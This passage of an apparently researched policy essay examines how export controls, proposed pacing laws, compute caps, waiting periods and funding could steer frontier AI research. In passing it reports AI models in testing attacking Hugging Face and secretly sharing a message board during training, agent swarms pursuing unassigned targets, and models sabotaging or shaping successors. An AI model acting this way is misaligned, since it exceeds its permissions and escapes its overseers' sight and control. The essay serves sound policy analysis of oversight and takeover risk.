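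Efficient methods weaken the controls too, because labs can do more with each chip they obtain. When handling a million tokens of text, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. American labs can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on many more chips, so the methods may do little to close the gap between the countries. But a fixed supply of chips still limits China less each year. Much of the change that the controls caused in Chinese research has gone toward reducing the controls' effect.

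### Acting before the government does

Changes that labs make in anticipation of outside pressure are harder to document, because a lab that drops a project before anyone objects leaves no public record of it. The evidence would have to show that the lab changed its plans before officials acted, and because it expected them to act.

In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. This is a fairly clear case of a lab responding to what regulators might do. Meta changed where it would offer the models, but it still trained them.

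According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Chinese companies also stockpiled chips when controls threatened their supply. A stockpile lets a company continue its existing research for longer, so it weakens the pressure to change direction in anticipation of controls.

Several events of 2026 look like labs anticipating government action, but they came after officials had acted. Anthropic was already under export controls when it added the safeguards that Crilly's *Security expert* (2026) mentions, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Anthropic did move staff onto safeguards before it launched Fable 5, without being ordered to. But the model was unusually good at hacking, and customers, insurers and Anthropic's own safety policy all gave the company reasons to be careful.

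Labs now have more reason to anticipate government pressure. In an October 2026 interview with The Information, Emil Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said the June controls came within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to pull back its model. A senior official had already told Fox Business that the company's reaction to the government's concerns led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

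A lab can infer from these statements that it should consult officials early and agree when they ask for a delay. Labs seem to have understood this. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models and regular consultation around major launches. This anticipatory compliance affects release plans, but neither official named a training method or line of research that a lab should avoid.

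Companies can adapt much more precisely to a published limit. Nvidia knew which chips it could sell to China, so it slowed the link between H800 chips enough to comply. This worked until October 2023, when the United States extended its controls to the H800. An AI lab that wanted to keep its research acceptable to Washington would have no published limit to aim for, since the White House keeps even its testing framework secret.

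Political goodwill is also an unstable guide for a research programme that may take years. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the federal AI testing centre to report to it informally. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If labs come to think that its judgments depend on the White House, they have a reason to please political officials as well as to pass the tests. What pleases those officials could change with the next appointment or election.

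Fear of government action could also push research in a direction that worries officials more, because a lab that expects trouble at release might keep its best model for internal research. Lost revenue would give the lab a strong reason not to wait long, but the government would have less contact with the model in the meantime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June directive for coming after the launch and without agreed thresholds. If a lab knew the thresholds, it could at least plan to meet them.

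### Who does the research, and for whom

Outside pressure can also change research by affecting which people and projects are involved, even if no lab leader changes their mind. A government might make some researchers harder to hire, or give its data and problems to one lab instead of another. Over time, the work that officials favour would get more staff and better partners.

The possible effect on hiring is large. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Many of them will have since become US citizens or permanent residents, so a rule about foreign nationals would affect a smaller share. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, calls the June directive a de facto ban on Anthropic's most powerful model, but it was too brief to show whether excluding foreign staff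 would change a lab's projects. Visa and access rules would also be a clumsy way to steer research, because they sort people by nationality, and a lab's foreign staff may work on safety as easily as on anything else.

Partnerships offer more precise control, because the government picks the problem. Engineers whom Anthropic lends to the NSA work on tasks that matter to the agency, and what they learn could influence the company's later research on hacking and defence. The commercial explanation is strong here too, because companies pay for AI that finds flaws in their software, and Anthropic was already offering its Mythos models for that purpose. The NSA may have partnered with a lab that was already doing the kind of research it wanted.

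China's government has more ways to select projects, such as contracts, leased computing power and partnerships with state-owned companies. The Cairo Review warns that using them heavily could backfire, because a lab that loses its best researchers or answers mainly to bureaucrats may fall behind. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, though Beijing could press them to take part more easily than Washington could press American labs.

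The American government has been inconsistent in choosing its partners. Michael told The Information that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion, yet the NSA, which is part of the same department, had Anthropic's engineers working inside it. If the Pentagon does keep Anthropic out, it will give more of its research problems to other labs and lose its best opportunity to influence what Anthropic studies.

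## The view that government should limit research directly

People who hold this view want a legal rule about research itself, because a lab that shelves a project to please officials can resume it as soon as they lose interest. The rule might limit how much compute a lab may use to make its models more capable, or which models it may use to build the next ones. It would apply even if the lab had nothing to sell, so a lab could not avoid it by keeping a model in-house.

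Supporters of direct limits argue, in part, that harm can happen before a model is released. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face, and that the company learned only afterwards that models had shared a message board for months during training. A government test before release would have come too late in these cases. It would also come too late to stop someone from stealing a lab's methods or weights, which can happen long before there is a product.

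The other worry is speed. If AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors, a lab may have a dangerous model before it has understood the previous one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) writes that safe development depends on progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold capabilities back when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. California's disclosure law helps a little with judging risk, but no American law now in force provides capability restraint.

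### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,000 of them had signed it by 5 August, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. The signatories asked only for preparation, so they did not have to believe that it was already time to slow down.

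Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it had, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). The first was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents pursued targets that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

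In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, which is a precedent for embedded evaluators.

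*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, moves on to legislation and outlines a law built on five principles.

- **Risk assessment.** A lab would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would have to test frontier models.
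- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A lab would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Capabilities would advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

The first three would mostly give officials information. A lab could comply with them and still study whatever it liked, unless the government had the power to act on that information.

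In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means", so opponents were attacking ideas nobody held and supporters were promising benefits that might never arrive. The complaint was fair about the slogan, but several people had by then written down specific designs, which differ a good deal in how far they would intervene in a lab's internal work.

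### Permission to train

Government can limit research by requiring labs to get permission for it. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would require permission for research on the most advanced models and prohibit superintelligence outright. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the ban would cover any system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, and any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take power away from it.

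A ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would immediately stop work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

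A duty to submit a plan before development would affect research earlier than any American rule now in force. But the pause has a large gap. Its threshold covers every frontier model, since it is as low as the European Union's, but it counts only the operations used to train one system, and labs do most of their research in much smaller experiments. A lab could test new training methods on small models during the pause, then apply what it had learned once the department opened. Further training of its existing large models would be harder to justify, because they are already above the threshold.

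The bill might also ban too much. Roll Call describes a prohibition on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify a system's own functions. Any good language model can write a convincing lie when asked, so on a strict reading the deception clause would cover most chatbots. The department would have to decide how much deception to allow.

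Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading labs, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

Amodei's outline is much less detailed than a bill but addresses many of the same issues. He would let the government block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, according to a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A defined administrative process, which the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic lacked, would guard against secret or arbitrary decisions.

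| Stage | Sanders–Casar bill | Amodei's outline | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Charter, and a plan submitted to the department | Risk assessment by the lab | Research |
| During training | Pause on the largest systems until rules exist | Government may block a run | Research |
| Use of a new model inside the lab | Ban on systems that can modify their own functions | Waiting period; government may block internal use | Research |
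| Public release | Approval required | Mandatory testing; government may block | Release only |
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban on building or deploying it | No ban among the five principles | Research and release |

Sanders and Casar's charter system and Amodei's blocking power differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. A lab has to wait under the charter system, but under the blocking power it can carry on until someone finds the risk unacceptable and completes the administrative process, by which time a fast training run might be over. The blocking power would hinder harmless research much less, and it would not depend on a new department hiring its staff.

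Either way, officials have to judge a model's danger before it has done any harm. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that they can. He criticises an arrangement in which a lab must halt unless it convinces outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make such a case convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would rely on personal judgment, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and labs might go on as before with official approval.

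The events of June 2026 support him. The government and Anthropic could not agree on how serious one bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was, even though the model was finished and both sides could test it. They would have far more to disagree about if a lab had only started to train the model.

Westover also objects that a power to block dangerous models would be used too late, since it lets a lab continue at full speed until it has nearly built one. A driver heading for a cliff should brake early even if he knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than he thinks. Lifland still supports giving the government this power, arguing that companies would be worse judges of their own activities.

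### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project suggests that the government set a numerical limit on risk in advance and hold every company below it. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's planned work. The group gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per month. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit research foundation that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

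The 1% comes from a worked example. In it, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% without letting China get ahead. Dividing the risk among three leading companies over the 18 months gives an average of roughly 1% per company per month.

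The calculation works only if the dangerous period stays at about 18 months. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months create a combined risk of about 42%. But the policy is meant to slow development, which could lengthen that period. Over 30 months, the same 1% monthly ceiling would permit a combined risk of about 60%, and regulators would have to lower the ceiling to a little under 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. Unless regulators also limit the total, the combined risk could keep growing even if every company complied every month.

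The AI Futures Project itself calls the 1% "enormously high". By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But the group also thinks labs would struggle to get as low as 1%, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than expected.

A risk ceiling could influence more research decisions than any of the other designs. A lab near its limit could switch to a safer but less efficient training method, spend more on monitoring its AI agents, or withdraw a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. A lab with strong evidence of safety could speed up, whereas a rule about compute would reward neither that evidence nor these precautions.

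The ceiling is also the easiest design to abuse, since an official who disliked a company could pressure the assessors, and nobody could prove that their estimate was biased. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. The ceiling would also be hard to put into practice, because METR's risk report, the closest existing model for such assessments, contains no numerical estimates of risk.

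In August, the AI Futures Project called the ceiling its best guess at the ideal system but said it needed more preparation. By the end of November, Westover was arguing on the group's blog that labs should slow down immediately under cruder rules while the science of risk assessment develops.

### Waiting periods and age limits

The waiting period in Amodei's outline is a cruder rule of this kind. He proposes 60 to 90 days at first for models with "significantly greater capabilities", and would let a qualified agency extend the period substantially. His reasoning, quoted in Lifland's reply, is that labs have long used AI for routine tasks such as filtering data, which he considers harmless, but that a model that builds its successor without human understanding would be dangerous. A delay separates the two without requiring anyone to define exactly where one becomes the other.

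A waiting period slows a lab only slightly while people do most of the research, but much more once AI does. Suppose a model takes 300 days to help produce its successor. A 75-day wait makes each generation 25% longer. If the model took only 30 days, the same wait would make each generation 105 days, three and a half times as long. Both figures are too high, because a real lab would keep working with its older models during the wait, but the rule would still slow research most when self-improvement was fastest. People who doubt that AI will ever improve itself quickly have less reason to oppose the rule, because on their view it would rarely matter.

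Lifland, who works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, estimated how much time the wait would gain. He also estimated the effect of two steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. One is an experimental 14-day wait after it trains each model that "advances the frontier". The other is a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

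| Measure | Modelled median delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
| 14 day wait | About 2 weeks to the former; about 4 weeks to the latter | Stays in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement |
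| Six-week pre-training delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |

The estimates for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pre-training delay. No lab has yet fully automated its research, so nobody can check such forecasts against experience, and they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

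In these estimates, a wait delays full automation of AI research by about its own length, and the later milestone by nearly twice that. The pre-training delay sets these milestones back far less for its length because the lab's researchers keep running experiments during it and can use what they learn when the run starts. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei may well be right about the commercial cost, which depends on when a product comes out, but that is different from the effect on research.

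Lifland rightly calls his assumption of full coverage generous. Amodei's wait applies only to significantly more capable models, so a lab could try to avoid it by splitting one large advance into several small ones. To prevent this, an agency would have to compare each new version with the last one that had completed the wait.

A limit based on a model's training date would avoid some of that argument. The AI Futures Project suggests that labs do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Westover suggests six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026. The ban would keep research tools at their January 2026 level for as long as it lasted, whereas a rolling limit would let them keep improving, with a delay.

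A long enough lag would also reverse the usual order by letting the public use a model before the lab could use it for research. A nine-month limit would probably do this, so outsiders could discover each model's faults first. The lag would also delay when a badly aligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

To apply an age limit, someone has to decide what counts as AI research. Asking a new model to fix a bug in a billing system is ordinary work, but asking it to fix one in training code is research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade.

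### Compute allocation rules

A compute allocation rule lets a lab use its newest models for research, but limits how many chips it can use for that research. In the AI Futures Project's main example, at least 70% of a lab's compute would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research that the lab publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running the AI models that do research.

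Suppose a lab uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for research, and safety work takes 6% of the research chips, the share Anthropic estimated for itself in one week of July 2026.

| Use | Chips before the rule | Chips under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Safety research | 3,600 | 25,000 |
| Capability research | 56,400 | 5,000 |

Capability research would lose 91% of its chips. Some of the safety work would probably make models more capable too, and the AI Futures Project assumes this would help capability research as much as another 5% of the lab's compute. Capability research would then have the equivalent of 10,000 chips, a cut of 82%. The lab could use 75% more chips to earn money if it found enough customers.

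The large share for customers makes the rule affordable, but a lab could try to use that share for research. It might pay another company to generate training data with the lab's model and then buy the data back, or train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on anything they save while serving customers. Auditors working inside each lab would check that the customers were real.

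Publication is meant to deter labs from using the safety share for capability research, which outsiders find hard to tell apart from safety research. A lab that secretly used its safety chips to improve its models would have to publish the results, so it would pay for the whole project and share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid using the lab's best models and methods in safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and raise the share once the publication rules worked.

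Even a 5% minimum would require the imaginary lab to assign another 1,400 chips to safety and publish work that it might have kept private. Its 3,600 safety chips are 6% of its research compute but only 3.6% of its total compute.

In November, Larsen and Dean, also writing for the AI Futures Project, proposed a cap on the share of compute a lab can spend on capability research. This is simpler because the lab can divide the rest of its compute as it likes. Any project that makes models more capable counts toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. Their illustrative lab starts with 64% of its compute on capability research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year.

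Labs could begin without a new law. Larsen and Dean suggest that labs publicly disclose their compute use, perhaps every two weeks, at first as part of the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53. Because labs have to follow their frameworks, a voluntary promise about compute would then gain some legal force. Larsen and Dean want to move the disclosures to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial reporting, as soon as possible.

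Unlike a waiting period, a cap on the share of compute used for capability research loses force as a lab's total compute grows. Under the 5% limit, the imaginary lab could use its original 56,400 chips for capability research again once its total reached about 1.13 million, roughly 11 times its starting total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. At that rate, the lab would reach 1.13 million chips in about 20 months. The same arithmetic gives about a year for Larsen and Dean's cut from 64% to 15%, which matches their estimate of the delay.

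*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete and finds that it grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. On that model, a single cut in a lab's share of compute would set the lab back once, and progress would then return to its old speed. To slow progress permanently, the government would have to limit the growth of compute. The paper assumes, however, that AI cannot set off an explosion of progress through better software alone, and supporters of these rules fear that possibility most.

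Limiting the amount of compute used for research, rather than its share, would prevent the limit from loosening as a lab's total compute grows. Westover mentions holding spending on AI research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a lab approaches the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs to guard against evasion. Officials could adjust the tax rate, or let the cap rise over time, as they learned more about the risk. The essay favors this over a complete pause because nobody knows when the most dangerous period will come, and a government that stopped research too early would learn little about the danger ahead.

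Compute rules and waiting periods also slow research at different times. According to the AI Futures Project, a fixed compute share delays research mostly while models are still fairly weak. An age limit lets research go faster at that stage and slows it more later, when the dangers are greater and AI could be more useful for safety research. By that argument, the age limit is the better rule if auditors can enforce it.

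The bluntest compute rule would require labs to use all their chips for customers or leave them idle. This would amount to a pause, and the AI Futures Project offers it as a stopgap because the government could impose it with little preparation. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and a lab that expected the pause could generate training data beforehand to use afterwards.

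### Too weak, or too much in the labs' hands

The people who designed these rules doubt the rules would be enough. Larsen and Dean write that a year's delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would have to be used to agree on something more durable. Lifland supports Amodei's waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. His group had been more cautious in August, when some members thought aggressive pacing at that point would be only neutral or slightly good.

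Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If so, moderate delays might together provide much of that time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so if Lifland is right, no domestic rule could be enough on its own.

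In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) attacks the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary steps. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful lab adopts careful practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that the standard at the top is still "woefully inadequate" and that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead makes its rivals hurry. He agrees with Amodei, however, that a federal law should let states impose stricter rules and that obeying it should not protect a lab from lawsuits over harm it causes.

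Others object to a lab proposing the limits at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition pushes companies toward recklessness, but points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning and asks whether the industry should police itself. Casar told reporters that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

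This criticism applies much more to Anthropic's voluntary steps than to the law Amodei proposes. Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier and are therefore subject to the 14-day wait, and it can end the experiment at any time. Under that law, an agency could lengthen the wait, and evaluators inside the lab could see whether researchers had started using the model early.

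## The view that government should steer research with money and public projects

People who prefer inducement want the government to pay for the research it wants, or make that research cheaper, and leave other research alone. A lab then gains by doing what officials ask, whereas a compute cap or a waiting period restricts the lab and gives it a reason to look for ways around the rule. Officials also have less to define under inducement than under a ban, because they only need to describe the work they will pay for rather than everything they want to forbid.

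The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy, argued in a 2025 submission to the White House that public money can help direct AI research even though the industry already spends so much. Companies put most of their effort into commercial applications, it said, and less into making models reliable, securing them, and working out what happens inside them (a field called interpretability). The public would benefit from this neglected work, but a lab that pays for protection against Chinese state hackers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The precedents the institute cites include solar power, the early internet and the Human Genome Project.

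The main weakness of inducement is that it can add research but can't stop any. A lab can accept a grant for safety work and continue a dangerous project on its own chips. Supporters therefore need either an offer large enough to persuade the lab to drop the project or a plan for labs that refuse.

### The Institute for Progress proposal

The institute returned to the subject after the employees' letter of July 2026. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) made 23 recommendations for immediate action and described a plan that the government would use only if automated AI research became dangerous.

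Under the later plan, officials would first set thresholds specifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would consider giving it incentives to move staff and compute out of that research. The lab could move them to serving customers, building new applications, or making further automation safer. This safety work includes making models behave better and making society more resilient, for example by reducing security flaws in its software.

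Fist and colleagues do not think the automation of AI research justifies such a shift yet. They want CAISI, the federal testing centre, to write guidelines in advance, with advice from the labs and outside experts. The guidelines would set the thresholds, suggest how to divide resources between capability and safety research, and name lines of capability research that pose less risk. The guidelines would also explain how to move researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable.

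That leaves CAISI to work out the incentive, which is the hardest part. It could be a payment, a tax break or a penalty, but it would have to be very large to persuade a lab that expected to win the race by ignoring the threshold. If the lab still refused, the government would have to give up or turn to something like a compulsory compute allocation rule.

Most of the 23 immediate recommendations would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless, which was one of the criteria for choosing them. The most important for a lab's research is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, enough for 184 staff. CAISI could then place some of them inside labs and sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidise compute for their alignment teams, which try to make models behave as intended. Other recommendations would fund defences against cyberattacks and pandemics,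 or technology to verify how labs use their chips, and would mostly employ people outside the labs.

The $84 million would have to cover everything CAISI does. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, staff would take $46 million, leaving $38 million for testing, equipment and all the contracts with labs. Fist and colleagues call their figure a minimum and expect an actual effort to redirect research to need much more. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

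### Ways to pay for research

A grant pays researchers before they have results, so the funder chooses people and plans. Britain's AI Security Institute uses grants in its Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, researchers received between £50,000 and £1 million each, and the project can offer them cloud computing and help from the institute's scientists.

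The America COMPETES Act lets the heads of US federal agencies run prize competitions, which private donors can fund. A prize pays only for success, which works well when the funder can describe the goal exactly but doesn't know who will reach it, as with making a chip enclosure that resists tampering. Alignment as a whole is a poor fit because nobody has a test that would show a model was safe in every situation, though a funder could offer prizes for narrower results. Prizes also favour people who can afford to do the work before being paid, and a single state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Institute for Progress.

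A purchase commitment is a government promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets a set standard. The institute's 2025 submission suggests this for interpretability, with defence and intelligence agencies setting the standard. The military has a practical use for a tool that finds hidden faults in a model, so a lab could expect a real customer as well as a subsidy.

The United States already subsidises company research through a tax credit. Under the simplified version, the credit equals 14% of a company's qualifying research spending above a baseline, which is half its average over the previous three years. Rented computing time can qualify. The credit treats safety and capability research alike, so it lowers the cost of research without steering it. Congress could offer a higher rate for safety research, but tax officials would have to decide which experiments qualified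 as safety research. A lab with no taxable profit would also have to wait for most of the benefit.

Public compute programs give researchers computing power instead of money. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot run with industry, has provided it for projects on AI reliability and other subjects. Universities gain most because few can afford large experiments, while a frontier lab already has far more chips than the program could lend it.

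Governments can also run research programmes themselves. The 2025 submission proposes an interpretability programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, and another that would use AI to write software with a mathematical proof that it contains no bugs. Researchers took five years to produce such a proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system. In a public programme, officials choose the research question and can require publication, but they must compete with the labs for scientists.

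Finally, officials can bargain with faster permits as well as money. The submission proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for data centres of at least five gigawatts, which would take several nuclear reactors to supply. In return, companies would have to protect their models against state-backed hackers. This offer gives officials more leverage than a small grant, because a delayed data centre holds up everything a lab plans to run in it.

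### What governments spend

Britain has published the clearest figures. The first round of its Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that over 800 applied. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It has also given £60 million to AI labs at Oxford and University College London. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes this as a grassroots approach by a country that knows it can't match big technology companies on money or compute.

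The largest American pledge, announced in July, is $5 billion for AI in government-backed science. The money would help scientists use AI rather than pay labs to make it safer. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding is still set to fall in 2027. Congress has not settled that budget, and the stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

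Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. The last column of the table shows how long it took to spend each amount in the table at that rate.

| Programme | Amount | What it pays for | Equivalent in Anthropic's compute spending |
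|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million ($36 million) | Alignment research, mostly outside the labs | 8 hours |
| CAISI, proposed yearly budget | $84 million | Staff, testing and contracts with labs | 19 hours |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, public money | £100 million ($134 million) | AI that detects biological threats | 30 hours |
| AI Security Institute, extra funding | £120 million ($161 million) | Testing, research and technical standards | A day and a half |
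| US pledge for AI in science | $5 billion | Scientists' use of AI | Six and a half weeks |

The comparison understates what the public money can do, because much of Anthropic's compute serves customers. If half of that compute went to research, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, and safety work took 6% of that half, the share Anthropic estimated for one week in July, safety research would use about $300 million of compute a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. Doubling that at public expense would cost about 14 times CAISI's whole proposed budget.

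A subsidy doesn't have to cover the whole cost of a project, only enough to make the lab prefer it. That amount depends on what else the lab could do with the chips. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a month of capability research could be worth far more to a lab than the chips cost to rent, because it might decide who leads the industry. A fixed subsidy would then lose its influence just when officials most wanted labs to change their research. Paying every leading lab to slow down together would help, since none would fall behind the others, but it would cost several times as much.

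### Stem cells after 2001

The best evidence on whether funding conditions redirect research comes from biology. In 1998 scientists at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Their method destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. He put no limits on private or state money.

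*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect of Bush's policy using citations, since scientists normally cite the discoveries they build on. It compared 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells with 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that had its breakthrough in the same year and that the policy did not affect. It counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each group before and after 2001. If Americans fell behind in stem cells but kept up in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

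American stem cell research fell 35 to 40% short of the level the comparison predicted. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American output recovered over the next four years. Output from scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, and the shortfall was smaller for papers written with foreign partners than for purely American ones.

Furman and colleagues conclude that scientists who had the means worked around the policy. Harvard raised money from philanthropists, and private funding for the field roughly matched federal funding. But scientists with both private and federal money had to work on the newer cell lines in physically separate laboratories. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because it took time and resources from other work.

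Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted publications instead of citations and found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. Both studies found an early lag and then a recovery, but Vakili and colleagues followed the field for three more years, so the early lag has less weight in their total, which helps reconcile the two results. They also cite research showing that American work on creating new cell lines, which the policy had targeted, did decline.

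State governments filled part of the gap, providing $250 million in 2007. From about that year, publications rose sharply in the five states that had begun funding the research early and declined in the states that never funded it. This suggests that funding decisions can attract research as well as discourage it. Some of the difference would probably have appeared anyway, because states such as California and Massachusetts already had strong biology departments and had more reason to pay.

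Vakili and colleagues also compared countries. Those that constrained human embryonic stem cell research, typically by making it illegal, took part in only 11% of papers on it from 1999 to 2010, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers. Private donations could not free scientists in Germany or Japan from these limits. Public attitudes in those countries may explain some of the gap, but it was much larger and lasted longer than any gap the American funding limits produced.

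### Dangerous viruses and recombinant DNA

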